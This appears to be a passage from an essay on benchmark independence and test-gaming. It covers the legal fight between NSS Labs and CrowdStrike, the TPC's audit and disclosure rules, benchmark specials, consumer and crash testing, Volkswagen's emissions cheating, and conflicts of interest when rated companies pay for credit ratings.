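
A professional tester has more reason to risk publishing despite a ban, because it sells its results. NSS Labs, a Texas company, sold reports comparing security products. It also ran private tests for vendors under confidentiality agreements, which led to its dispute with CrowdStrike.

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to run private tests of Falcon, its software for protecting computers against attacks. CrowdStrike was unhappy with how NSS Labs ran them, and more testing did not satisfy it. NSS Labs then announced that it would include Falcon in a public comparison, and got a copy through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited access by third parties and "any competitive analysis". In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop NSS Labs from presenting its results at a big security conference four days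 later.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block NSS Labs' report. CrowdStrike had not shown that NSS Labs used anything confidential from the private tests. NSS Labs had not clicked through the standard terms, and the court found no evidence that it knew of Constellation's contract. Any breach of that contract was Constellation's and had already happened. The report described how Falcon handled various threats and revealed no trade secrets. The judge also cited the 2016 Act as a sign of the public's interest in performance tests, and thought that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut any incorrect result.

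This was a good but narrow outcome for independent testing. The court was deciding whether to grant an emergency order, and it did not decide whether CrowdStrike's ban would bind a customer who had accepted it. It also suggested that a company that lent its copy to a tester might be liable, which is a serious obstacle for testers who depend on customers' help.

NSS Labs published the report, which gave Falcon a "caution" rating, but retracted the result two years later. The companies settled their lawsuits in May 2019 on confidential terms. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS Labs' acknowledgement that its testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". TechTarget's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS Labs also apologised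 to CrowdStrike. A statement made to end a lawsuit is weaker evidence than a voluntary one, but NSS Labs had already conceded that the results were partly incomplete.

The vendors' defence was apparently right in this case. NSS Labs had set CrowdStrike's product up badly, and buyers had the wrong result for 27 months. The judge had worried that an order against NSS Labs would do lasting harm, because people lose interest in tests of old products once new ones are on sale. By the same reasoning, the retraction came too late to help CrowdStrike much. An earlier correction would have required NSS Labs to publish enough about its settings for others to spot the mistake. A publication ban would have kept accurate results from buyers as well as this wrong one.

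In September 2018 NSS Labs sued the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), to which most such companies belonged. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to use licences that barred comparative tests, and to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's new standard. The standard required testers to disclose their test plans to vendors in advance. NSS Labs argued that this would let vendors prepare their products for the particular threats in the test.

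In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* (2019), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. The case against ESET was especially weak because ESET had voted against the standard and the complaint did not allege that ESET's own licences contained the restrictions. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs later dropped the suit. CrowdStrike had already left the case through the settlement, so no court decided whether vendors had colluded over their licence terms.

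Cisco stopped a test much more simply, by withholding the digital key its software needed to run. NSS Labs had invited Cisco to take part in a comparison of software that manages the network connections between a company's offices. Cisco disagreed with the test method and withdrew, so NSS Labs bought Cisco's product, Viptela, for between $30,000 and $40,000. Cisco refused to supply the key and offered a refund. NSS Labs published its comparison without testing Viptela.

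Viptela's licence contained a publication ban, but Cisco never had to rely on it because it could refuse to grant a licence. As Aber told TechTarget, "There's no obligation to give someone a license." Cisco therefore had nothing to prove. CrowdStrike had needed to persuade a judge that it would probably win its case, that it would suffer harm money could not repair, and that an order would serve the public, and it failed on all three points. Cisco lost some goodwill by refusing, since readers could wonder what it was hiding, but the refusal also left them without a test result.

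It was unusual for a vendor to use this tactic against a paying customer, but vendors had long used a version of it against the press. The FindLaw article cites reports that magazines left products out of comparisons because the manufacturer would not lend them a copy and then pointed to the no-benchmark clause in its customer agreement. A vendor can refuse access most easily when it runs the product on its own computers and can close a customer's account at any time, as AI developers can when they offer a model through an API.

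NSS Labs closed in October 2020. It blamed the pandemic, but TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* reports that former employees said its financial troubles had started well before. In these accounts, neither the company nor the former employees blamed the vendors' restrictions.

### Vendors that dropped their bans

The most visible retreat from these bans came in November 2021, when Databricks announced an official record on TPC-DS, a benchmark for complex analytical queries. It also claimed that its product was 2.7 times as fast as its competitor Snowflake's and delivered 12 times the performance for the price. Snowflake ran the benchmark itself, published different results and said that the two products offered comparable performance for the price. Two days later, Databricks replied that it stood by its numbers.

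That month, Databricks replaced its own publication ban with a reciprocal clause that it called a "DeWitt Embrace Clause", almost word for word the same as Amazon's. Olsson and Xin admitted that the company had used a ban because it was the industry standard, and listed Oracle and Snowflake among the other vendors that did. Snowflake then removed its ban too.

The timing fits Autor's argument about the paintings. Databricks dropped its ban when it had a record to advertise, and Snowflake would have seemed to be hiding something if it had kept its own. A vendor with a slow product and loyal customers has much less reason to drop its ban. The two companies could now test each other openly, but buyers reading their posts still had two sets of numbers from interested parties, as with DEC and IBM in the 1980s.

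In June 2022 Cube's list had ten vendors with publication bans, including Oracle, Microsoft for SQL Server, and Google Cloud. Four had reciprocal clauses. Another 14, all hosted services and some not yet on sale, had no ban, and Snowflake was now in this group. Many of the 14 did prohibit "abusive" benchmarking, a term vendors have some room to interpret.

The change was incomplete even at Databricks. The company also offers customers Google's AI models, and its terms for those models, in a November 2025 copy, let customers benchmark them but not publish the results.

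## Audited benchmarks and full disclosure

DeWitt and Levine point out that once bans stopped customers from publishing database results, the results had to come from vendors. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an association of hardware and software companies, therefore tried to make vendors' tests trustworthy. It started with a few of its present rules and added most of the others after a dispute showed they were needed.

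### The first rules, 1987 to 1991

Jim Gray tried out two of the TPC's main ideas, full disclosure and auditing, before the TPC existed. In 1987 he organised a run of DebitCredit, his bank-transaction benchmark, for his employer, Tandem. The run, which he called "Top Gun" after the film, reached 208 transactions per second (tps), a rate the TPC describes as phenomenal for the time. Tandem published a full disclosure report, a public document with everything needed to check and repeat the run, including the system's price. The run also had an audit, in which a qualified outsider who could see more than the public checked Tandem's claim. The auditor's report disclosed Tandem's shortage of terminals, so readers could allow for it.

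The industry analyst Omri Serlin, with Gray's encouragement, brought the TPC's founders together in August 1988. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989. Shanley explains that TPC-A kept the bank transaction but relaxed some of Gray's requirements. It required 90% of transactions to finish within two seconds, instead of 95% within one, and vendors had to simulate 10 terminals per tps instead of 100. In return, they had to include the terminals in the price. Vendors also had to show that the database kept its records correct when many transactions ran at once and when the machine failed. DeWitt and Levine recall that the failure tests uncovered "countless recovery bugs", even in mature products.

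Every TPC-A result needed a full disclosure report, but the TPC only recommended an audit. Vendors began publishing results in July 1990, and the TPC soon found that disclosure was not enough, because rivals raised objections to the reports and there was no process for handling them. During 1990 and 1991, the TPC gave that job to its Technical Advisory Board. The board investigates a challenge and makes a recommendation, and then all TPC members vote. If they find a serious breach of the rules, the TPC removes the result from its official list.

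Advertising caused the next dispute. By spring 1991 dozens of companies had TPC results, and several ran campaigns that claimed far more than their results supported. The TPC could check results but had no say over what vendors wrote about them. In June 1991 it adopted fair-use rules requiring publicity to be accurate, suitably complete and careful. Shanley thinks the rules largely stopped companies from claiming results they did not have, but admits that the press and buyers still found the TPC too lenient about benchmarketing.

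The members also disagreed about what to measure. Makers of servers and database software wanted a benchmark without terminals or a network, much like the old TP1. Opponents said this would inflate speeds and make systems look cheap. The supporters won, and TPC-B appeared in August 1990. Its results had their own unit, tpsB, so a careful reader could tell them from results in tpsA. Buyers had little influence on the decision because the companies that sold the products held the votes.

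### Oracle's discrete transactions

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a Massachusetts consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results. The option, called discrete transactions, held back a transaction's changes until commit, so the database didn't have to record how to undo them. It suited only short transactions, such as a TPC-A deposit, that changed a few records and didn't need to read back their own changes. Standish argued that a typical customer wouldn't use the option, which would make it a benchmark special, a feature or version built to raise a benchmark score without helping real users.

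Oracle answered that it had followed the rules, and Shanley concedes that this argument had some merit. The TPC required commercially available software, and the option was part of a product that anyone could buy. No rule mentioned benchmark specials. The accusation still got wide coverage, including a *Network World* headline that the option discredited TPC-A.

The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special, but in September 1993 it changed the rules for everybody by passing Clause 0.2. The clause prohibits any system, product, technology or pricing whose main purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". It took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994. Oracle decided not to test its option against the clause, and by October it had withdrawn all its results. The withdrawal looks a little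 like an admission, though Oracle may simply have thought that ageing results weren't worth defending.

Clause 0.2 is hard to apply because it depends on a feature's purpose. Almost any feature will help some customer, and a bank with very simple deposits might have found this one useful. The problem is worse for simpler benchmarks. DeWitt and Levine believe that TPC-A and TPC-B failed because they were so simple, since it is easy to build a benchmark special for a trivial transaction.

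Auditors can catch at least one crude kind of benchmark special, in which a database recognises a well-known benchmark query and follows a plan that its programmers prepared by hand. In *Database benchmarks*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Szárnyas (2026) shows how to counter this by replacing the names of tables and columns with meaningless strings. The query's meaning stays the same, but the database no longer recognises it and has to work out its own plan.

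The Oracle affair also led the TPC, in late 1993, to create a group of certified auditors who had to approve every result before publication. Before that, a rival could challenge a result only after the vendor had published and advertised it, and by then the harm to competitors and to the TPC's reputation was done.

### From test run to published entry

In June 2026, for example, Dell published a TPC-H score of 5,489,326 for a server running a database from Exasol. TPC-H is a benchmark of 22 analytical queries about a wholesale business, and its score is a composite rate of queries per hour, here on a 1,000-gigabyte database. Dell gave the price as $25.01 per thousand units of score, which works out to about $137,000 for the whole system.

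Dell is the test sponsor, the company that submits the result. Under the TPC's policies (2024), the sponsor chooses an auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. This is the most obvious weakness, because an auditor with a reputation for strictness may get less work. But auditors also depend on the TPC's member companies, which include the sponsor's competitors. To be certified, a candidate normally has to score at least 85% on an exam, work alongside an existing auditor, and satisfy an interview panel from the member companies. The members then vote on the certification and can later revoke it by a simple majority.

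Dell runs the benchmark itself. The auditor checks that the programs, hardware and prices follow the rules, that the test method is reliable, and that the output of each run is valid. The auditor can demand direct access to staff and machines, and a score far above earlier ones is a reason to check more closely. Szárnyas adds that auditors can repeat runs and do extra checks. Where a rule is ambiguous, they should choose the stricter reading.

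Auditors don't check everything. Under the TPC's policies, they are meant to concentrate on the method, while the sponsor vouches for the truth of the information it discloses. The TPC warns that an audit "does not guarantee compliance".

Competitors do the rest of the checking, so they need the details of the test. The TPC's rules (2015) require the sponsor to file its full disclosure report on the day it announces the result. The report contains the source code, configuration files, price quotes and the auditor's letter, and must be detailed enough for another member to recreate the result. Competitors may also copy the sponsor's tuning and test programs for their own TPC runs.

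Dell can advertise the result at once, but under the 2015 rules other members have 60 days to challenge any part of it, which would be until 22 August 2026. Dell could not avoid the review by withdrawing the result early. If a product goes on sale after the result is published, members have until 60 days after the sale date to challenge the parts that nobody could examine at first. Once a result has passed the review, members can reopen it only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability.

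If Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) objected to Dell's result, it would send a written challenge to Dell and to the Technical Advisory Board, and Dell would have seven days to answer. If that did not settle the matter, the board, made up of seven representatives of member companies, would hear both sides and make a recommendation. A result is non-compliant if its errors together change the speed or price-performance figure by more than 2%, or if it breaches Clause 0.2. If the errors have a smaller effect, the result can stay, but the sponsor has 30 days to publish an explanation, including the size of the effect.

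Some of these arrangements favour members over the public. A board member can vote on a case that involves their own company. The TPC keeps a non-compliant result on its public list, marked as withdrawn, for only 120 days. After that, the result appears only on a list for members, so a buyer who looks a year later can't see which vendors have lost a challenge.

The 2015 rules also cover a vendor that tests a competitor's product without permission. The result stays inside the TPC for 60 days, and the competitor can object that the tester did not make an honest effort to get the best performance. The rules therefore deal with complaints about faulty testing before publication, which would have helped CrowdStrike. They don't cancel a publication ban that the tester has accepted in a contract.

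### Fines for misleading advertisements

The best-known penalty under the fair-use rules also went to Oracle. In August 2009 Oracle, which was buying the computer maker Sun, advertised in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster". The ads made the comparison with IBM's published result on TPC-C, an order-processing benchmark that had replaced TPC-A. Oracle did not identify the faster system and promised to publish figures on 14 October. IBM complained, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*.

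On 29 September the TPC (2009) announced that it had reprimanded and fined Oracle and ordered it to stop running the advertisement, because members may base claims only on published results. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) gives the fine as $10,000.

Oracle later filed an official result. Its summary, TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009), lists 48 database processors, about six million simulated users, 7.6 million transactions a minute and a price of $18,083,745. IBM's result was about 6.1 million transactions a minute, so Oracle had been right that its system was faster. But nobody outside the two companies could have checked that in August, which is why the rule exists.

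The fine was less than a thousandth of that one system's price. Fines are also rare. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009) mentions only one earlier case, a $5,000 fine for Microsoft in 2005 over unsupported claims about SQL Server. The 2024 policies set fines of $500 to $2,000 for a major violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the member has committed another in the past four years. These sums are tiny for large companies, so the public reprimand and the order to withdraw the advertisement probably matter more. In theory the members could also expel an offender.

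The current TPC rules require an advertised claim to include a date and a link to each result, and a knowledgeable non-expert must be able to verify the claim from public information. Vendors can't quote estimated results, because nobody can verify an estimate. The TPC can only ask non-members to follow these rules, but it can defend its trademark if they misuse it.

### What the TPC-A record measured

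Vendors published about 300 TPC-A results before the benchmark was retired in 1995. The top score rose about 112-fold, from 33 tpsA in 1990 to 3,692.

Shanley warns that real performance did not rise nearly as much, and gives four reasons for the increase. Two are real improvements, since hardware and software got faster and vendors fixed performance bugs that the benchmark had exposed. The other two inflate the comparison. Vendors usually do very little tuning for their first run of a new benchmark, which they publish for bragging rights, so the starting point was low. They also learned from one another how best to run the test. The full disclosure reports must have helped, since each one showed competitors the setup behind the last record.

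The prices suggest a fifth reason, which Shanley does not mention. The record system cost about $18 million, roughly 21 times as much as the first system, which cost about $840,000. The price per tpsA fell by a factor of only about five, from $25,500 to $4,873. That drop is a better guide to what buyers gained, although it too includes some benefit from practice. These figures can be compared because Gray insisted on publishing prices.

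### Peer review at SPEC and MLPerf

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which also dates from 1988, publishes widely used processor benchmarks. A committee from the member companies peer-reviews each result before SPEC publishes it, and the vendor doesn't have to hire an auditor. The vendor must disclose its settings, and customers must be able to buy the product within about three months, compared with six under the TPC's rules.

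SPEC's peer reviewers missed a benchmark special that affected more than 2,600 published processor results. SPEC marked those results as non-compliant in early 2024. Vendors had produced them with an Intel compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. SPEC found that the compiler contained an optimization based on advance knowledge of one of the test programs, which made that program run faster. The reviewers could see which compiler and settings a vendor had used, but not the optimization inside the compiler.

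MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a similar benchmark for AI hardware. It measures how quickly a system trains or runs a given AI model while reaching a required accuracy. Vendors submit results by a common deadline and then inspect one another's submissions before publication. Systems that customers can already buy or rent have a separate category, so they aren't compared with prototypes. MLCommons can also send an auditor to check selected submissions. This costs much less than the TPC's audit of every result, and vendors still have a reason to be careful because they don't know whether they will be selected.

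A small company would find even this route hard. Engineers from the chipmaker AMD describe a year of work to publish competitive MLPerf results, and a high barrier to entry for newcomers, according to a newsletter's summary of their paper (TPC, 2025). They thought the work worthwhile, partly because customers ask for such figures when they invite bids. MLPerf results help those customers choose hardware, but they don't show which AI model writes better programs or gives better answers, because the vendors all run the same models.

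### Who still takes part

TPC-A alone had attracted about 60 results a year, but the TPC recorded only seven new results between December 2025 and 23 June 2026. They came from the hardware makers Dell, Lenovo and HPE, the database company Timecho, and the Korean technology association TTA. Alibaba Cloud added a TPC-H result on 29 June, which was still the newest for that benchmark in late September (TPC, 2026). Oracle, Microsoft, Databricks and Snowflake sponsored none of these eight results. On TPC-DS, the benchmark that Databricks and Snowflake had argued over, the newest result that the TPC (2025) listed in July 2025 was from February.

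Cost is probably one reason. Szárnyas has seen the problem as an organiser through his work for the Linked Data Benchmark Council (LDBC), now the Graph Data Council. The council copied the TPC's approach to audits and prices for graph databases, which store networks of connected records. Its audits usually take three to four months, much longer than sponsors expect. Some sponsors start an audit without having read the specification properly or with parts of the benchmark missing. Rented cloud machines have also caused trouble, because some were far slower on the second run than on the first.

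LDBC has also struggled for money. It began with a European Union research grant of €2.7 million and later relied on fees of about €50,000 a year, which it has raised to about €150,000 since 2025. Some companies join to stop benchmark changes that would disadvantage their products. Several members have asked LDBC to put less emphasis on benchmarks.

Szárnyas, who has also worked for a database vendor since 2023, still thinks that benchmarks have "tremendous value". Buyers use LDBC's audited results when they invite bids, and the top speed on one of its tests rose about 30-fold in five years. Some of that increase probably came from practice and bigger machines, as it did with TPC-A.

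Vendors have easier ways to get a benchmark result. ClickBench, a popular benchmark for analytical databases, covers more than 75 systems, and a fast system can finish it in under 20 minutes. Anyone can submit results, with few restrictions on how they set up the system. But the database vendor ClickHouse designed and maintains ClickBench, so other vendors are again being measured on a competitor's benchmark.

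The TPC is looking for something in between. It sponsors HammerDB, a free program for testing databases. In June 2026, HammerDB (2026) presented a prototype for publishing results through the TPC without a formal audit. A user uploads a result with its settings and measurements, and others review it in public. Customers as well as vendors could use it, provided their contracts allow them to publish.

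None of these checks covers a result that the sponsor decides not to file. If Dell's run had gone badly, Dell could have kept the result private, and the auditor would have had to do the same. The TPC encourages sponsors to let auditors discuss compliance problems with one another, whether or not the result is published, but sponsors can refuse. The public list therefore contains mostly results that sponsors wanted to advertise. A buyer can trust those results more than an ordinary vendor claim but can't learn from the list how unlisted products would have done.

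The tests also become outdated. TPC-H dates from 1999, so vendors have had 27 years to tune for the same 22 queries. The pricing rules assume that a customer pays for three years of hardware or cloud service with round-the-clock support. Szárnyas points out that this doesn't fit cloud databases that charge by use. Replacing an old benchmark is slow, because vendors have to adopt the new one before it is useful for comparisons. The TPC released TPC-DS in 2011, but the first audited result came in 2018.

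The TPC is developing a benchmark for generative AI. According to the TPC's 2025 newsletter, the benchmark will measure the speed and price of a complete system, as well as the quality of its output. The developers, from Intel, Dell, HPE and Red Hat, expect results to be hard to repeat because a small change in the wording of a prompt, the version of the model or the hardware can alter the output.

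## Independent testers in other industries

A tester's independence is easier to judge by asking separately who pays for the test, who picks the sample (the particular item tested), who designs the test, and who decides whether to publish the result. Different parties often do these things. For example, a TPC sponsor pays the auditor, picks the machine and can keep a bad result private, but the TPC's members design the benchmark together.

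A manufacturer can influence the result if it makes any of these decisions, for example by picking its best unit as the sample. Even a tester that makes all four itself can be wrong, as NSS Labs was about CrowdStrike.

### Buying the product in a shop

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, spends $33 million a year on testing products and gets all its money from members and donors, according to its *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*. It accepts no advertising. Its staff decide which products to rate and develop the test methods, partly from members' suggestions.

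Consumer Reports also refuses free samples. Its staff, or anonymous "secret shoppers", pay full retail price where other customers shop, so a manufacturer can't prepare a special unit for the laboratory. They buy in several parts of the country because some products, such as house paint, vary by region. Shops will sell a loudspeaker to anyone, so its manufacturer can't easily block a test by withholding the product, as software vendors did when they refused to lend magazines a copy.

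Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy* forbids companies from using its ratings in advertising. This removes a temptation to inflate ratings, since a tester that sold companies the right to quote its ratings would earn money mainly from good ones.

The manufacturer can still sue over what a review says. In May 1970, the magazine wrote that instruments heard through a new Bose loudspeaker system "seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and tended to wander about the room". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)* recounts that Bose sued the publisher, Consumers Union, after the magazine refused to retract the article. The trial court ruled for Bose on its claim of product disparagement, which concerns false and damaging statements about a product, but an appeals court reversed the judgment. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion,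 the appeals judges found it difficult even to tell whether the sentence about wandering instruments was true.

The Supreme Court's 1984 finding that the evidence did not prove actual malice protects reviewers less firmly than people often assume. Bose had not contested the actual malice standard on appeal, so, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out, the Court never directly decided whether the standard applies to criticism of products. An appeals court later left the question open too, in a case that Suzuki brought against Consumers Union. Consumers Union also did not finally win the Bose case until 14 years after the review, and a tester with less money might not have survived that long.

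### Crash tests funded by insurers

Car insurers pay when people crash, so they gain from knowing which cars protect their occupants. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS designs its own tests and publishes the ratings by make and model. It can buy almost any car from a dealer, so a carmaker can't avoid a rating by refusing to cooperate.

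Insurers' interests differ somewhat from drivers' because insurers save money when cars get safer, but the buyer pays for the extra steel and airbags. IIHS, which insurers fund, argues that safety features aren't to blame for high car prices. That view suits insurers, though it may well be right.

In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's long-running frontal test, 40% of a car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 virtually every car earned a good rating in this test, but drivers of these cars were still dying in frontal crashes. The institute's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only a small part of the car's front.

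IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the front corner had struck a tree. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Engineers measure how far the wreckage pushes into the cabin and what the crash does to the dummy, and judge how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

Carmakers had not designed for this test. At first only about 10% of the cars earned a good rating, and 40% were poor, partly because a corner impact often misses the main rail of the car's frame, so the cabin and other parts have to take most of the force. Virtually every car now earns a good rating. Carmakers evidently could build cars to withstand such impacts, but had less reason to before anyone published the results.

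*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compared how often drivers of cars with different ratings died in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the car's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one, but the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

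A poor rating is therefore a useful warning, but drivers' survival barely differed between cars rated good and those rated acceptable. The 12% figure probably understates the benefit in corner impacts, because federal crash databases don't identify them and the researchers had to count all frontal crashes. However, IIHS was evaluating its own ratings, and cars with good ratings also tend to be newer designs, which may be safer in other ways.

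IIHS found a much larger effect for its side-impact test. Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011) reports that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The study covered only cars with side airbags, so the airbags alone can't explain the difference. Carmakers had adapted to this test as well. About a third of the cars earned a good rating in the test's first two years, and by the time of the study 78% of current designs did, according to Automotive Fleet.

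The institute's latest test, which simulates a rear impact to assess whiplash protection, has also started with few good ratings. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs earned one.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Carmakers test their own cars' exhaust emissions under a regulator's rules. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designs and publishes the test, called the Federal Test Procedure. The carmaker supplies the car, runs the test, and sends the EPA the results with a description of the engine and its emissions controls. It can't sell the car without the EPA's certificate. The EPA itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year.

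In the main city test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds for 31 minutes, covering 11 miles. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains that regulators publish the pattern so that an independent party can run the test fairly. But carmakers then also know exactly when a car has to be clean. General Motors had already exploited a similar weakness. Regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off, and from 1991 to 1995 the company's Cadillacs switched to a more polluting fuel mixture when it was on. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

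In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful gases, were about to become much stricter. In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a car that met the limits and attracted enough customers. One method of removing NOx, for instance, used more fuel and produced more soot, which would clog the soot filter. Engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that cut NOx fully only during a test. Some of them objected in autumn 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

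Contag and colleagues analysed the code in the engine's computer and worked out how the software recognised a test. If temperatures and air pressure were in an ordinary range when the engine started, the car began in its clean mode. The software then kept comparing distance travelled with time elapsed. A car in an official test covers a known distance in, say, ten minutes, while a car in ordinary traffic usually covers a different distance. The software stored upper and lower distance limits for several official tests. Once the car was outside the limits for every test, the software switched it to road mode, in which it emitted far more NOx.

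This design's mistakes were mostly safe for Volkswagen, because it might keep a car clean on the road but was unlikely to let one pollute in the laboratory. By 2012, however, parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that too much time in clean mode was straining the exhaust system. They reversed the design so that cars started in road mode and switched to clean mode when they detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in customers' existing cars and told the owners it was an improvement.

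### The road tests in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that European diesels emitted far more NOx on the road than the limits allowed. It hired West Virginia University to test diesel emissions in the United States. The researchers proposed a budget of $193,662 and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

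Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California, along highways, through cities and up and down a mountain road (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The first car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

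The first two cars had also been tested in the laboratory of California's air regulator, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, well below the limit of about 0.04. This comparison was the strongest part of the study, because the same cars passed in the laboratory and failed on the road. The road tests even had one advantage, because they began with warm engines, which usually emit less than cold ones. Some gap between road and laboratory is normal, and Carder later said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times over a whole trip would not be surprising. The first car's gap was far larger. But the researchers had tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to those, and their measurements could not show why the emissions rose.

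The first two cars were Volkswagens. Company employees learned of the results in March 2014, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns, and offered supposed fixes. California's regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulator that the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi had deleted thousands of documents by the time Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

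A cheap outside study found the discrepancy, but Volkswagen explained it only after a regulator threatened to stop sales. Without that threat, the company could probably have kept blaming driving patterns, because the researchers had no right to see its software.

Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 of these cars in the United States and later admitted that 11 million worldwide contained such software. It pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

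Most of the harm from the cheating fell on people who had not bought the cars but breathed their exhaust near the road. *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, cites an official estimate that nitrogen dioxide causes more than 70,000 early deaths in Europe each year, though this figure covers all sources of the gas. Some owners even gained, because Audi's 3.0-litre engines used less of the fluid that removes NOx, so the cars could have a smaller tank for it and a bigger boot. Volkswagen also deceived its customers, who thought they were buying a "clean diesel". But they could drive the car for years without noticing anything wrong, so their complaints and reviews would not have exposed the cheating.

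### Reforms after the scandal

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its checks would also screen for such software. The European Union made larger changes, described in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). New models must pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, and carmakers must declare how their software adjusts emissions. National authorities must check cars already in use. The European Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine carmakers. Outside groups can also run official tests, and carmakers must give them the necessary data, though the cost of testing may discourage many of them.

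By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met the new road limit of 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. This was a big improvement on the two previous generations of diesels, which had averaged about 800 and 450 on the road. The road limit was still more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. The road test doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, so a carmaker could still design a car to be clean only within the test's conditions. The Court of Auditors suggests testing cars outside those conditions as well.

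Carmakers could also lower their official figures without such software. The old European laboratory test had loopholes that let them adjust the brakes, choose favourable tyres or disconnect the alternator. Between 2001 and 2016, the official carbon dioxide emissions of new cars fell by almost 31%, but the ICCT estimated that their emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

### Payment, sampling and surprise

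The best evidence about the effects of payment comes from credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

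*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points.

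Once companies were paying S&P, it raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings might have been better informed, if companies told S&P more once they were paying it, and some later research supports this explanation. But better information alone would not obviously produce that pattern. The effect was modest, so payment by the rated company seems to bias judgements without making them worthless.

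Payment by users can also cause bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which ratings favoured the interests of the investors who paid for them, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An investor who already owns a bond does not want its rating to fall. The ICCT campaigns for cleaner transport, so it too had an interest in the road tests, but California's regulator could check the results with its own measurements.

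West Virginia University caught Volkswagen by changing the test. Buying a car at retail and running the official test would not have caught the company. Retail buying protects against a specially prepared sample, but Volkswagen had put the software in all of these cars, so one from a showroom would have passed as easily as one from the factory.

After IIHS publishes a new crash test, carmakers design for it, so they are unprepared only the first time. The institute wants them to do this, because a cabin strong enough to withstand the test barrier will also help in a real crash. Volkswagen also designed for a known emissions test, but its software detected when a car was being tested, so passing did not reduce pollution on the road.

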